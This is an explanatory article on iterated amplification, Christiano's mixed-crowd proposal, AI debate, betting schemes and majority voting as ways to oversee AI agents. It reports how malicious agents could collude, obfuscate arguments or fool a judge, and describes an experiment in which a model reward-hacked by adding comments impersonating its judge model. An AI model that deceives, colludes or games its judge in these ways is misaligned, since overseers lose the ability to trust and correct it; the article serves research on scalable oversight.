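# Iterated amplification and how to boost weakly helpful AI agents into strongly helpful ones

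## What is iterated amplification, and what is a weakly helpful agent?

Iterated amplification is a family of methods for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do work that people can neither do nor grade themselves. An overseer, the person or trusted process whose judgement the system should serve, works through a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI agent. Developers then train a new agent to produce in one quick step the answers that the group reached slowly. The new agent replaces the old one, and the process repeats. The main author of the approach is Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI systems that try to do what people want.

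In an early blog post, Christiano considered a related problem with a worse starting point, in which only some of the available agents want to help and nobody knows which. He asked whether a suitable procedure could still get useful work out of them and, if so, whether repeating it would turn agents that help a little into agents that help a great deal.

### The loop in outline

Iterated amplification alternates between two operations, amplification and distillation. Amplification is any procedure that combines many calls to an agent into a group that is slower than a single call but does better. Distillation trains a single fast agent to reproduce what the group does. An agent here is an AI system, or one run of it, that answers questions or proposes actions, so ten runs of the same model make a group of ten agents.

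In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version of the loop, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M), so M₁ learns to imitate Amp(M₀), M₂ learns to imitate Amp(M₁), and so on. If all goes well, the human's assistant improves with each round.

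*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. One copy of the agent might estimate costs, another might assess how well each design serves different groups of passengers, and a third might search for risks. The human decides what to ask and how much each answer should count. That weighing involves value judgements, such as which risks a city should accept, and the hope is that the agent learns them in the same training that makes it competent.

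Amplification can help even when the copies work together inefficiently. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the single agent can still learn from their joint answers. In rough terms, if amplification adds *a* to the agent's ability and distillation loses *d*, the agent improves in any round where *a* exceeds *d*.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero worked in much the same way. It searched through possible continuations of a game, which was slow but gave better moves than its neural network's first guess, and the network then learned to predict those moves. The rules of Go determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no outside score. Instead, the way the overseer breaks questions up and combines the answers implicitly defines what counts as a good answer.

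### Work that nobody can grade

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Dario Amodei describe two sources of this signal. A program can supply it for some tasks, such as by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order, and a person can supply it for others by labelling images or judging an agent's performance. Neither source is much use for managing every detail of a large computer network's security. The logs alone are more than one person can read, so a person can't do the job or tell whether an agent has done it well.

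Developers could wait to see how things turn out, but a new data point about the long-term health of a transit system takes about ten years to arrive. They could instead reward something easier to measure. Christiano and colleagues consider user-reported satisfaction, which is a fair stand-in for real benefit until an agent is trained heavily on it. The agent may then learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

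Iterated amplification requires less of the person. OpenAI assumes that a person can identify the smaller pieces that make up a given piece of the task, and can do the smallest pieces unaided. Someone who could not defend a whole network might still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two could interact. The same person can judge whether one line of a log file is suspicious. Training starts with pieces of that size and moves on to larger ones. The 2018 experiments tested this only on toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human, so they did not show whether people can break up real work in this way.

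### Three ways to be only weakly helpful

A weakly helpful agent is useful to the overseer somewhat more often than not, or only on easy tasks. In a weakly helpful population, only some members are helpful. These definitions cover three different defects: too little skill, random failure and wrong aims.

*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from Ought, a research organisation that has run delegation experiments with human participants, begins with someone deciding whether to keep wearing glasses or have laser eye surgery. The patient doesn't feel able to judge this alone and has to rely on experts, who differ in what they know and what they want.

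Suppose the patient first asks an optician who is honest and careful but has never studied surgery. The problem is **too little skill**, so asking again tomorrow, or asking nine more opticians with the same training, won't help. It helps to break the question into parts. The optician can measure the eyes and report how the prescription has changed over the years, a nurse at the hospital can describe the recovery, and a published table gives the complication rates. None of these sources could settle the whole question alone, but together they may. Combining agents so that the group can do more than any member could alone is called capability amplification.

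A surgeon who knows the subject thoroughly might still misread one chart in ten, at random. Breaking the question up can make this kind of **random failure** worse. If the answer depends on ten readings and a single mistake spoils it, the answer is right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Having several surgeons read each chart reduces the error. If three surgeons read the same chart for a yes-or-no answer, and each errs independently one time in ten, the majority is wrong in just under 3% of cases. Combining agents so that the group fails less often by chance is called reliability amplification.

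An adviser with **wrong aims** can give bad advice despite being skilled. A surgeon at a clinic that earns a fee for every operation may never misread a chart and still slant their advice toward surgery. More skill would only make that advice more persuasive, and a second opinion from the same clinic would have the same slant. The patient needs an adviser with some reason to contradict the surgeon, and a way to check the points on which the two differ. An adviser's aims can also be wrong only in certain cases, as with a surgeon who gives sound advice on every procedure except the one that pays a commission. For an AI agent, those cases would be a set of inputs, possibly very rare ones, on which it fails badly. Security amplification means combining agents so that the group has fewer such inputs.

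Only one of the three defects, having the wrong aims, is a failure of alignment. An aligned agent is trying to do what the overseer wants, however skilled it is, so the untrained optician and the surgeon who misreads charts are both aligned. A corrigible agent accepts correction and helps the overseer notice and fix mistakes. Corrigibility is very useful in a weak agent because an optician who admits to knowing nothing about surgery shows the patient which remedy to use.

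### Splitting, filtering and aggregating

Splitting a task gives each agent a different, smaller question, and the overseer assembles the answers. Filtering and aggregation usually give every agent the same question. Filtering means producing several outputs and discarding those that fail a check. The patient might collect five written recommendations and throw out any that contradict the eye measurements. Aggregation means forming one output from several, say by majority vote or by acting only on the points that all five recommendations share. Both methods need a selector, meaning a vote, test, judge model or person that picks one output from several.

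A vote, or a filter that leaves one answer, can only return an answer that some member of the group already gave, so it can't supply knowledge that every member lacks. The 2018 work splits questions into pieces because splitting can supply such knowledge. But splitting assumes that each helper is honestly trying to answer its own piece, which isn't a safe assumption in a group with malicious members. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage of using copies of an agent instead of a team of people. Developers train every copy solely to solve the problem in front of it, so nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences.

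### The conjecture and its origin

Christiano had considered the same kind of crowd some years earlier, in the post *Delegating to a mixed crowd*. He imagines ten programs, each about as capable as a human. He suspects that at least one or two of them will behave helpfully, while the others may be malicious, and asks how to get useful work out of the group. Majority voting is unreliable because the helpful agents may well be outnumbered. The post instead offers what Christiano calls a very rough proposal, in which agents stake points on what the overseer would approve of and challenge one another's suggestions.

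Christiano himself raised the objection that one could simply find out which agents want to help and get rid of the rest. He agreed that knowing which agents want to help, and why, would matter most. But finding out could be hard. Perhaps no agent reliably wants to help in every context, or one does but shows no sign of it, and the overseer may need useful work in the meantime. The crowd of agents could also assist in the search. The overseer might not know how to recognise a helpful agent, but could approve or reject the steps of a process for recognising one, since such a process is generally easier to define.

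Christiano gave one more reason, which connects the post to iterated amplification. He wrote the procedure as a transform, "(helpful + ?) → (helpful)", which takes a helpful agent and others whose motives are unknown and produces something that behaves helpfully. He suggested that such a transform "may be a useful ingredient in building (helpful) to start with". Developers might use similar ideas at a lower level, inside a single system, or iterate the proposal to "amplify" slightly helpful agents until they are very helpful.

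The conjecture is only a couple of sentences long, with no worked-out argument behind it. It also leaves a gap, because the transform takes in a crowd with at least one helpful member, whereas a slightly helpful agent may be a single system that helps only some of the time. One way to close the gap is to treat separate runs of the system as the crowd, since a few runs may go well on a question even if most go badly. This works only to the extent that the runs differ. If the system gets a question wrong every time, the crowd has no helpful member on that question.

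The post probably dates from 2014. Christiano's round-up *Recent AI safety work* lists it among his new writing, next to a companion piece about settling disputes by betting, *Of arguments and wagers*, which Christiano dated to 2014 when he reposted it in 2020. The companion piece was also motivated by the problem of delegating decisions to very intelligent machines. Christiano wrote in the round-up that both pieces "have a ways to go until they could be useful". He was more hopeful there about approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action they predict an overseer would approve of. The discussion beneath the round-up already contains an early form of the loop, in which the overseer can use the agent's help in deciding what to approve, so the agent comes to work for the approval of overseer and agent together.

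Both lines of thought appear in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index of about forty posts that Christiano labelled as speculations. By March 2016, the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2016), was reporting a new proposal from Christiano called bootstrapped approval-maximization. Christiano completed a doctorate in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, according to an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), and his paper with Shlegeris and Amodei followed in October 2018. By then, the malicious members of the crowd were no longer part of the proposal. In the standard short definition of iterated amplification on the forum LessWrong, developers begin with weak but aligned AI systems and use each one to build a slightly smarter system that is still aligned. Under the mixed-crowd conjecture, developers could begin with less, because not all of the initial systems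 would need to be aligned.

### Two tests

Any step that combines agents must make the group more capable than its members while preserving their good aims. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the proposal, Ajeya Cotra describes the hope that the system will stay aligned with the user's interests while performing as well as the state of the art. Cotra adds the condition that any parts that did not come from training, such as search or logic, must also preserve alignment.

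A group can pass either test and fail the other. Ten well-meaning agents who all lack the same piece of knowledge can vote and still do no better than one of them. Another group might produce far more effective plans than any member could, but for an end that the overseer would reject if they understood it. The test of aims is stricter for a mixed group, because some members have no good aims and the group has to act on those of the helpful few. Christiano described the consequences of failing this test in the AXRP interview. If AI systems come to do almost all of a society's work while having goals that conflict with the society's, his best guess is that the systems will achieve their goals. People would also struggle to take the work back, because they would have nobody comparable to give it to.

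## How could useful work be got from a crowd in which only some agents are helpful?

In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, Christiano proposes letting the agents check one another, with the overseer stepping in only when two of them disagree. Because malicious agents may outnumber helpful ones by eight to two, an agent gains influence by correctly predicting what the overseer would approve of, not by siding with the majority.

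### Points, proposals and challenges

Each of the ten agents runs slowly in its own environment and starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on extra computing power. At any time it may propose an action, such as an instruction for a robot, a message to the overseer or a change to the rules of the scheme itself. The agent claims that the overseer would approve the action, and sets a price by estimating what the overseer would willingly pay for the time it spent thinking the action up. Any other agent may challenge the action or the price, and the overseer settles the dispute. If no challenge succeeds, the action goes ahead and the proposer collects its fee. If one succeeds, the action doesn't happen and the proposer has to compensate the challenger.

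Christiano gave no figures, so suppose every agent starts with 100 points and agents 3 and 8 are the helpful ones. Agent 7 proposes a program that will speed up a company's payroll, and asks for 20 points in return. The program would also copy the staff's bank details to an outside server. Agent 3 notices this and challenges the proposal, and each side stakes 10 points on the outcome. Agent 3 points to the line of code that sends the file. Agent 7 replies that the line makes a backup, and agent 3 shows that the company doesn't own the address. The overseer, who has read only this short exchange, sides with agent 3, so the program is never run. Agent 7 loses its 10-point stake to agent 3 and gives it another 15 points in compensation, which leaves agent 7 with 75 points and agent 3 with 125.

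After four such losses, agent 7 has no points left. Even if its seven malicious colleagues had all praised the program, the result would have been the same, because one successful challenge is enough to stop an action. Malicious agents can also use this rule to obstruct good proposals, but each time a challenge fails, they lose points to the helpful agents. If the malicious agents protect their points by proposing only actions the overseer would approve of, the overseer gets useful work from them too.

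A helpful agent can still run out of points. If each challenge ties up 10 points, an agent with 100 can keep only ten challenges open, and eight opponents could make more bad proposals than it can challenge. Christiano's remedy is to let an honest agent that sees a weakness in the rules propose a change immediately. This works as long as the agent's initial budget is large enough to convince the overseer.

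### Betting on what the judge will believe

All of this assumes that the overseer can settle frequent, complicated arguments between very intelligent parties while spending almost no time on them. *Of arguments and wagers* describes how that might work. In its example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty. Both want to convince Judy, who has less time and less background knowledge than either of them.

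Judy could ask each of the two to bet $100 on what she will believe about the effect of the minimum wage after hearing them both out. If one declines, she treats the matter as settled and skips the arguments. If both accept, she listens, and whoever convinces her wins the bet. Because the bet is on Judy's eventual opinion, it can be paid out without anyone establishing the true effect of the minimum wage.

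The odds Alice and Bob accept carry more information than a plain yes or no. Suppose each thinks they have a two-in-three chance of winning, and so will risk $200 to win $100. Judy can take the other side of both bets and end up $100 ahead whoever wins. If Alice wins the argument, Judy pays her $100 and collects $200 from Bob, and if Bob wins, Judy does the reverse. This is arbitrage, a guaranteed profit from conflicting odds, and it pays for Judy's time without giving her a reason to favour either side.

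At small stakes such a gap nearly always exists, since most people would accept bad odds on ten cents for a chance to win Judy over. She therefore keeps raising the stakes until Alice and Bob accept nearly the same odds or the gap becomes large enough to pay for her time. If their odds nearly match, she adopts them as her own estimate without hearing the argument. Otherwise, she hears the argument and keeps the profit. A commenter, cousin_it, objected that the final odds would depend on which of the two was richer and could bear more risk. Christiano replied that the method needs only one of them to be willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth, and that Judy can give each side a budget of her minutes to risk.

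Most of the saving comes from betting on parts of an argument. Alice might offer a short summary of what a particular study shows. If Bob thinks the summary is misleading, he offers another, and they bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. They can split that dispute into smaller ones in the same way. Judy learns what she would have believed about each intermediate claim if she had looked into it, and can use those beliefs to settle questions too large for her to examine whole. To stop people winning on technicalities, she reads each claim as she would have before the argument began. Bob can't, for example, call an algorithm "efficient" and later reveal that he meant a technical sense Judy didn't know.

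For a long argument, Christiano replaces dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. She hands out as many points as the minutes she is willing to spend in total, and anyone who runs out can make no more claims. If there are N comparable claims to bet on, the stake on each should be no more than about 1/√N of the pool. Over N independent, even bets, wins and losses partly cancel, leaving a typical net gain or loss of about √N stakes. With a pool of 600 minutes and 100 claims, the limit is 60 minutes per claim, and a typical net gain or loss is ten stakes, or the whole pool. With larger stakes, an honest arguer could run out of points through bad luck alone. At the limit, the stakes add up to 6,000 minutes, ten times what Judy has set aside. If each claim rests on further claims that people can also dispute, the ratio of total stakes to Judy's time can grow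 exponentially.

Christiano's example is a disagreement about the number of trees in North America. Judy knows nothing about trees, while Alice and Bob are experts, and one of them is lying. The experts start by giving separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. A false total requires a false figure for at least one country, and the honest expert bets against that figure. They then split that country, say at the Mississippi, and continue until they are arguing about the trees on one hill, which anyone can count. The three countries cover about 22 million square kilometres, so if each step halves the area, it takes about 25 steps to reach one square kilometre. A liar who foresees this won't bet much on the original figure. When both experts are honest but have different information, they have a reason to settle the matter between themselves, since Judy keeps the profit from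 any disagreement they bring to her.

### What the scheme takes for granted

Ruling on one proposed action at a time is easier than finding out which agents want to help, but it still depends heavily on the arguments. Christiano guessed that the scheme would work if and only if the arguments worked. In the payroll example, agent 3 has to notice the suspicious line, explain it in terms the overseer can follow, and win the argument. If agent 7 is more persuasive, agent 3 loses points to it instead, and the scheme drives out the helpful agents.

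The scheme also needs an agent willing to object. Christiano thought collusion would become a significant concern in a crowd of agents that care only about collecting points. Suppose one of them proposes an action worth 20 points and asks 60 for it. Another could earn 15 by disputing the price. But if they all keep quiet, each can overcharge by 40 on its own turn, and only the overseer loses. A helpful agent would break the collusion, because it cares about the outcome and would dispute the price even at a loss to itself.

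The experts in the betting scheme could collude too. On anything more complicated than a yes-or-no question, cousin_it pointed out, Alice and Bob might cooperate to mislead Judy, which would be especially frightening if they were AI systems. Christiano accepted that the scheme needs one expert to advocate the truth, and wrote that in general it depends on "there being some density of experts who want to argue for the truth". The mixed crowd meets that condition by assumption, because one or two in ten of its members are helpful.

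### Two agents with opposed interests

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed replacing the crowd with two competing AI agents, neither of which has to be helpful. Each agent sees a question and gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. Developers train the agents by having them play this game repeatedly. One agent's gain is always the other's loss, so neither can benefit by keeping quiet about the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever both were honest, but decided against it because nobody can define honesty in advance, and the pair could tell the judge lies that agreed with each other.

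The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an agent that wants only to win does best by telling the truth. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about other considerations such as the beaches or the weather. If both agents are strong, each picks the line of argument that the other is least able to answer, so a single exchange gives evidence about all the possible exchanges.

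Counting the prime numbers below a very large number shows how much work this can save. Alice states a total for the whole range and another for its lower half. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half. For a range of a trillion numbers, about 40 divisions bring them to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues turned this into a general theorem about a judge with polynomial time, which means the number of steps the judge can take grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one agent's answer. If the judge instead watches a perfectly played debate, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount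 of memory and unlimited time.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with MNIST handwritten digits, using an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, so the liar's commitment accounted for about half of the improvement over random pixels.

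### Flaws that neither side can find

In the tree-counting example, the honest expert always knows which half of the map contains the false figure. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that people arguing about physics problems often don't know where the error is. They tested debate with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever the dishonest side found a new trick. For instance, to deal with deliberate ambiguity, they let a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which would not know what had been argued since. They had no such fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that some step must therefore be faulty, but neither can tell which.

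Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could always say which would be able to factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

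Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to recognise this trick. They worried more about arguments made of ordinary-looking claims, and they give a recipe for constructing them. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. Before long the debater is either defending something true or has collected several plausible falsehoods to build on. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

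Betting doesn't help the judge. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. An honest debater who doesn't know which one can be 99.9% confident in each step, while the opponent claims 100%, so they have almost nothing to bet on. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 99% chance of finding them all correct, as they would be in a sound argument. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few. They thought the same limit might apply to iterated amplification, which also relies on breaking questions into pieces.

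### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by giving the second debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses if she has it wrong. In the middle rounds, the scoring compares Bob's earlier estimate with the probability implied by his estimates for the next set of subclaims, and in the last round it relies on human judgement.

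Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice does the same with that subclaim, Bob's error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice knows the argument is flawed but gains almost nothing from knowing it, because each of Bob's estimates is reasonable.

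An honest Alice has to be able to do better than this. The guarantee depends on a property called ρ-stability. Suppose each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of flipping between true and false. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If they pick that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being discredited and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. By contrast, an argument with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100.

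The main theorem covers a debate with d levels of subclaims. If an honest Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, however Bob plays. If Alice is right on only a fraction of the questions and Bob plays well, she can expect at most that fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error term. To play that well, Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice and must be able to call on her abilities. The gap between these payoffs shrinks quickly as ρ or d grows. With three levels, the guaranteed honest payoff is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and one in 100 million when ρ is 100. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

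The protocol can't distinguish a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. This is safe, but it makes the protocol less useful because it also rejects true answers that have no stable argument behind them. How much less useful depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't establish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that arose from the original definition of stability.

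### Do weaker judges reach better verdicts?

Researchers have tested whether a judge who knows less than the debaters does better after hearing them argue, which Christiano said everything else in his proposal depended on. None of these experiments included his crowd of ten with points and prices. In earlier studies, debate helped mainly when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. The 2026 experiments mostly gave the judge the same material as the debaters, which is a harder test because the debaters can help only by reasoning better.

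In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge arguments about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants who judged a debate alone picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Other participants judged a "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one statement, true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

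Debate made these judges more accurate, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy was higher when their confidence was taken into account. With individual judgements pooled and weighted by each judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Among individual judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right.

AI judges gained less than the human participants, and some did worse after debate. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop too large to be chance. Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the humans. But Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold false beliefs about the topics, which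 left plenty of room for improvement. Under those instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with advice from a single consultant, using two AI judges to assess statements about Covid and climate change. The consultant produced larger gains than debate when it argued for the truth, but large losses when it didn't. Debate gave steadier results, especially for the weaker judge, so an overseer who can't tell helpful agents from malicious ones has good reason to prefer it.

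*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why some AI judges benefit from debate and others don't. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer defend its solution without a critic. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, based on a review of correct verdicts.

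| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

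In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it. Because there were only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the instructions, since a simpler prompt cut the first pair's improvement to 7.3 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

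These tests used models without further training, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train agents through debate, which gives them an incentive to find a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models this way at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In ordinary RLAIF, without debate, the model learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

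In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more the less the judge believed the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for answers they knew to be correct. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy holding steady after the peak, instead of declining, than on the small gain of about two percentage points from adding the critic. Steady accuracy is very useful because someone training a model on problems with no known answers couldn't tell when to stop.

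They also approximated a malicious agent by instructing the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. This was a mild test, since a bad motive that comes from a prompt is probably easier to remove than one a model has learned. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply undid part of the damage, so further rounds can help a weak judge during training, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

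The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches players to fool the judge by default, unless developers restrict them in some such way. In Christiano's crowd, a critic like that would be a malicious agent that could block any good proposal and collect the helpful agents' points for doing so.

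## When does voting turn error-prone agents into a reliable group?

Majority voting only requires counting answers, without the judge that debate and betting need to follow an argument. If several agents answer the same question and their mistakes are accidental, the right answer should usually get more votes than any wrong one. How much voting improves reliability depends on how often each agent is right and whether the agents make mistakes on the same questions.

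### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. It applies when an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same chance of being right, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

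In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022), three jurors are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 14.4%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 25 jurors, the majority is right 84.6% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. More accurate voters can reach this reliability in far smaller groups. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives an example in which 13 voters are each right 80% of the time and their majority is right more than 99% of the time.

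The theorem also implies that when each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 2% of the time.

Grofman and colleagues extend the result to voters of unequal skill. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if the voters' average accuracy is above one half, and 0% if it is below. In Christiano's crowd of ten, suppose the two helpful agents are right 90% of the time and the eight malicious ones give the right answer 30% of the time to avoid suspicion. The average is 42%, so adding agents in the same proportions makes the majority less accurate.

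A unanimous vote can be less reliable than a split one. If two voters are each independently right 80% of the time and a third is always wrong, a unanimous verdict is always wrong, while a two-to-one verdict is right two-thirds of the time.

An overseer who knows how accurate each voter is can do better than a simple majority vote by weighting the votes. Berend and Kontorovich explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that, for independent voters and two equally likely answers, the best rule gives a voter with accuracy p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so one 90% voter can outweigh five 60% voters but not six. A voter who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, because their answer is good evidence for the opposite answer.

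The overseer has to estimate these accuracies, usually from earlier questions with known answers. Grofman and colleagues show that a voter's rate of agreement with the majority can be used instead. This works only if the majority is usually right. If most of the agents were malicious, it would give them the most weight.

### Average accuracy is not enough

A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, point out that jurors hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead most of them at once. Among cases with the same evidence, jurors' errors may well be independent. But when that evidence includes a convincing liar, each juror may be right less than half the time, and a larger jury then does worse. On more realistic assumptions, accuracy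 rises with group size but levels off below 100%.

Separate runs of one language model have the same limitation. For any given question, each run draws independently from the same distribution of answers, but some questions are much harder for the model than others. Suppose a model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over 101 runs raises its accuracy to about 98%. If it instead has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, its average is still 60%, but the same vote raises accuracy to nearly 100% on the easy half and lowers it to nearly zero on the hard half. Overall accuracy therefore falls to about 50%.

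Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested voting with 13 models and teams of up to 30 agents. The most common answer won, even without a majority. On school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time and a vote of five was right 34.1%. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose slightly, from 29.7% to 31.3%. At least one agent in a team of 30 had the right answer on 54.4% of the school problems, but that answer often lost the vote because a wrong one was more common.

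Most of the models had to answer before reasoning, which helps explain the low scores. When agents could see one another's answers and revise their own, a team of five reached 61.9% on the school problems after two rounds. But seeing one other agent's answers helped as much as seeing those of 29. Fortuna and Bertalanič think much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before committing to an answer. An agent working alone improved by 12.4 percentage points when it had five times the usual text allowance.

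### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Condorcet assumed that someone counts the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956 on how to build a dependable computer out of parts that sometimes fail. His basic method was to build three copies of a machine, feed them the same data and take the majority output, using a vote-counting part that could also fail.

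Say the counting part gives the wrong output with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η. The true majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Allowing for failures in the count, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1% and the inputs are wrong 10% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Using three such outputs as the inputs to another vote reduces the error rate to 1.4%, and a third round of voting reduces it to 1.1%. It then settles just above 1%, because voting can't reduce it below the error rate of the component that counts the votes.

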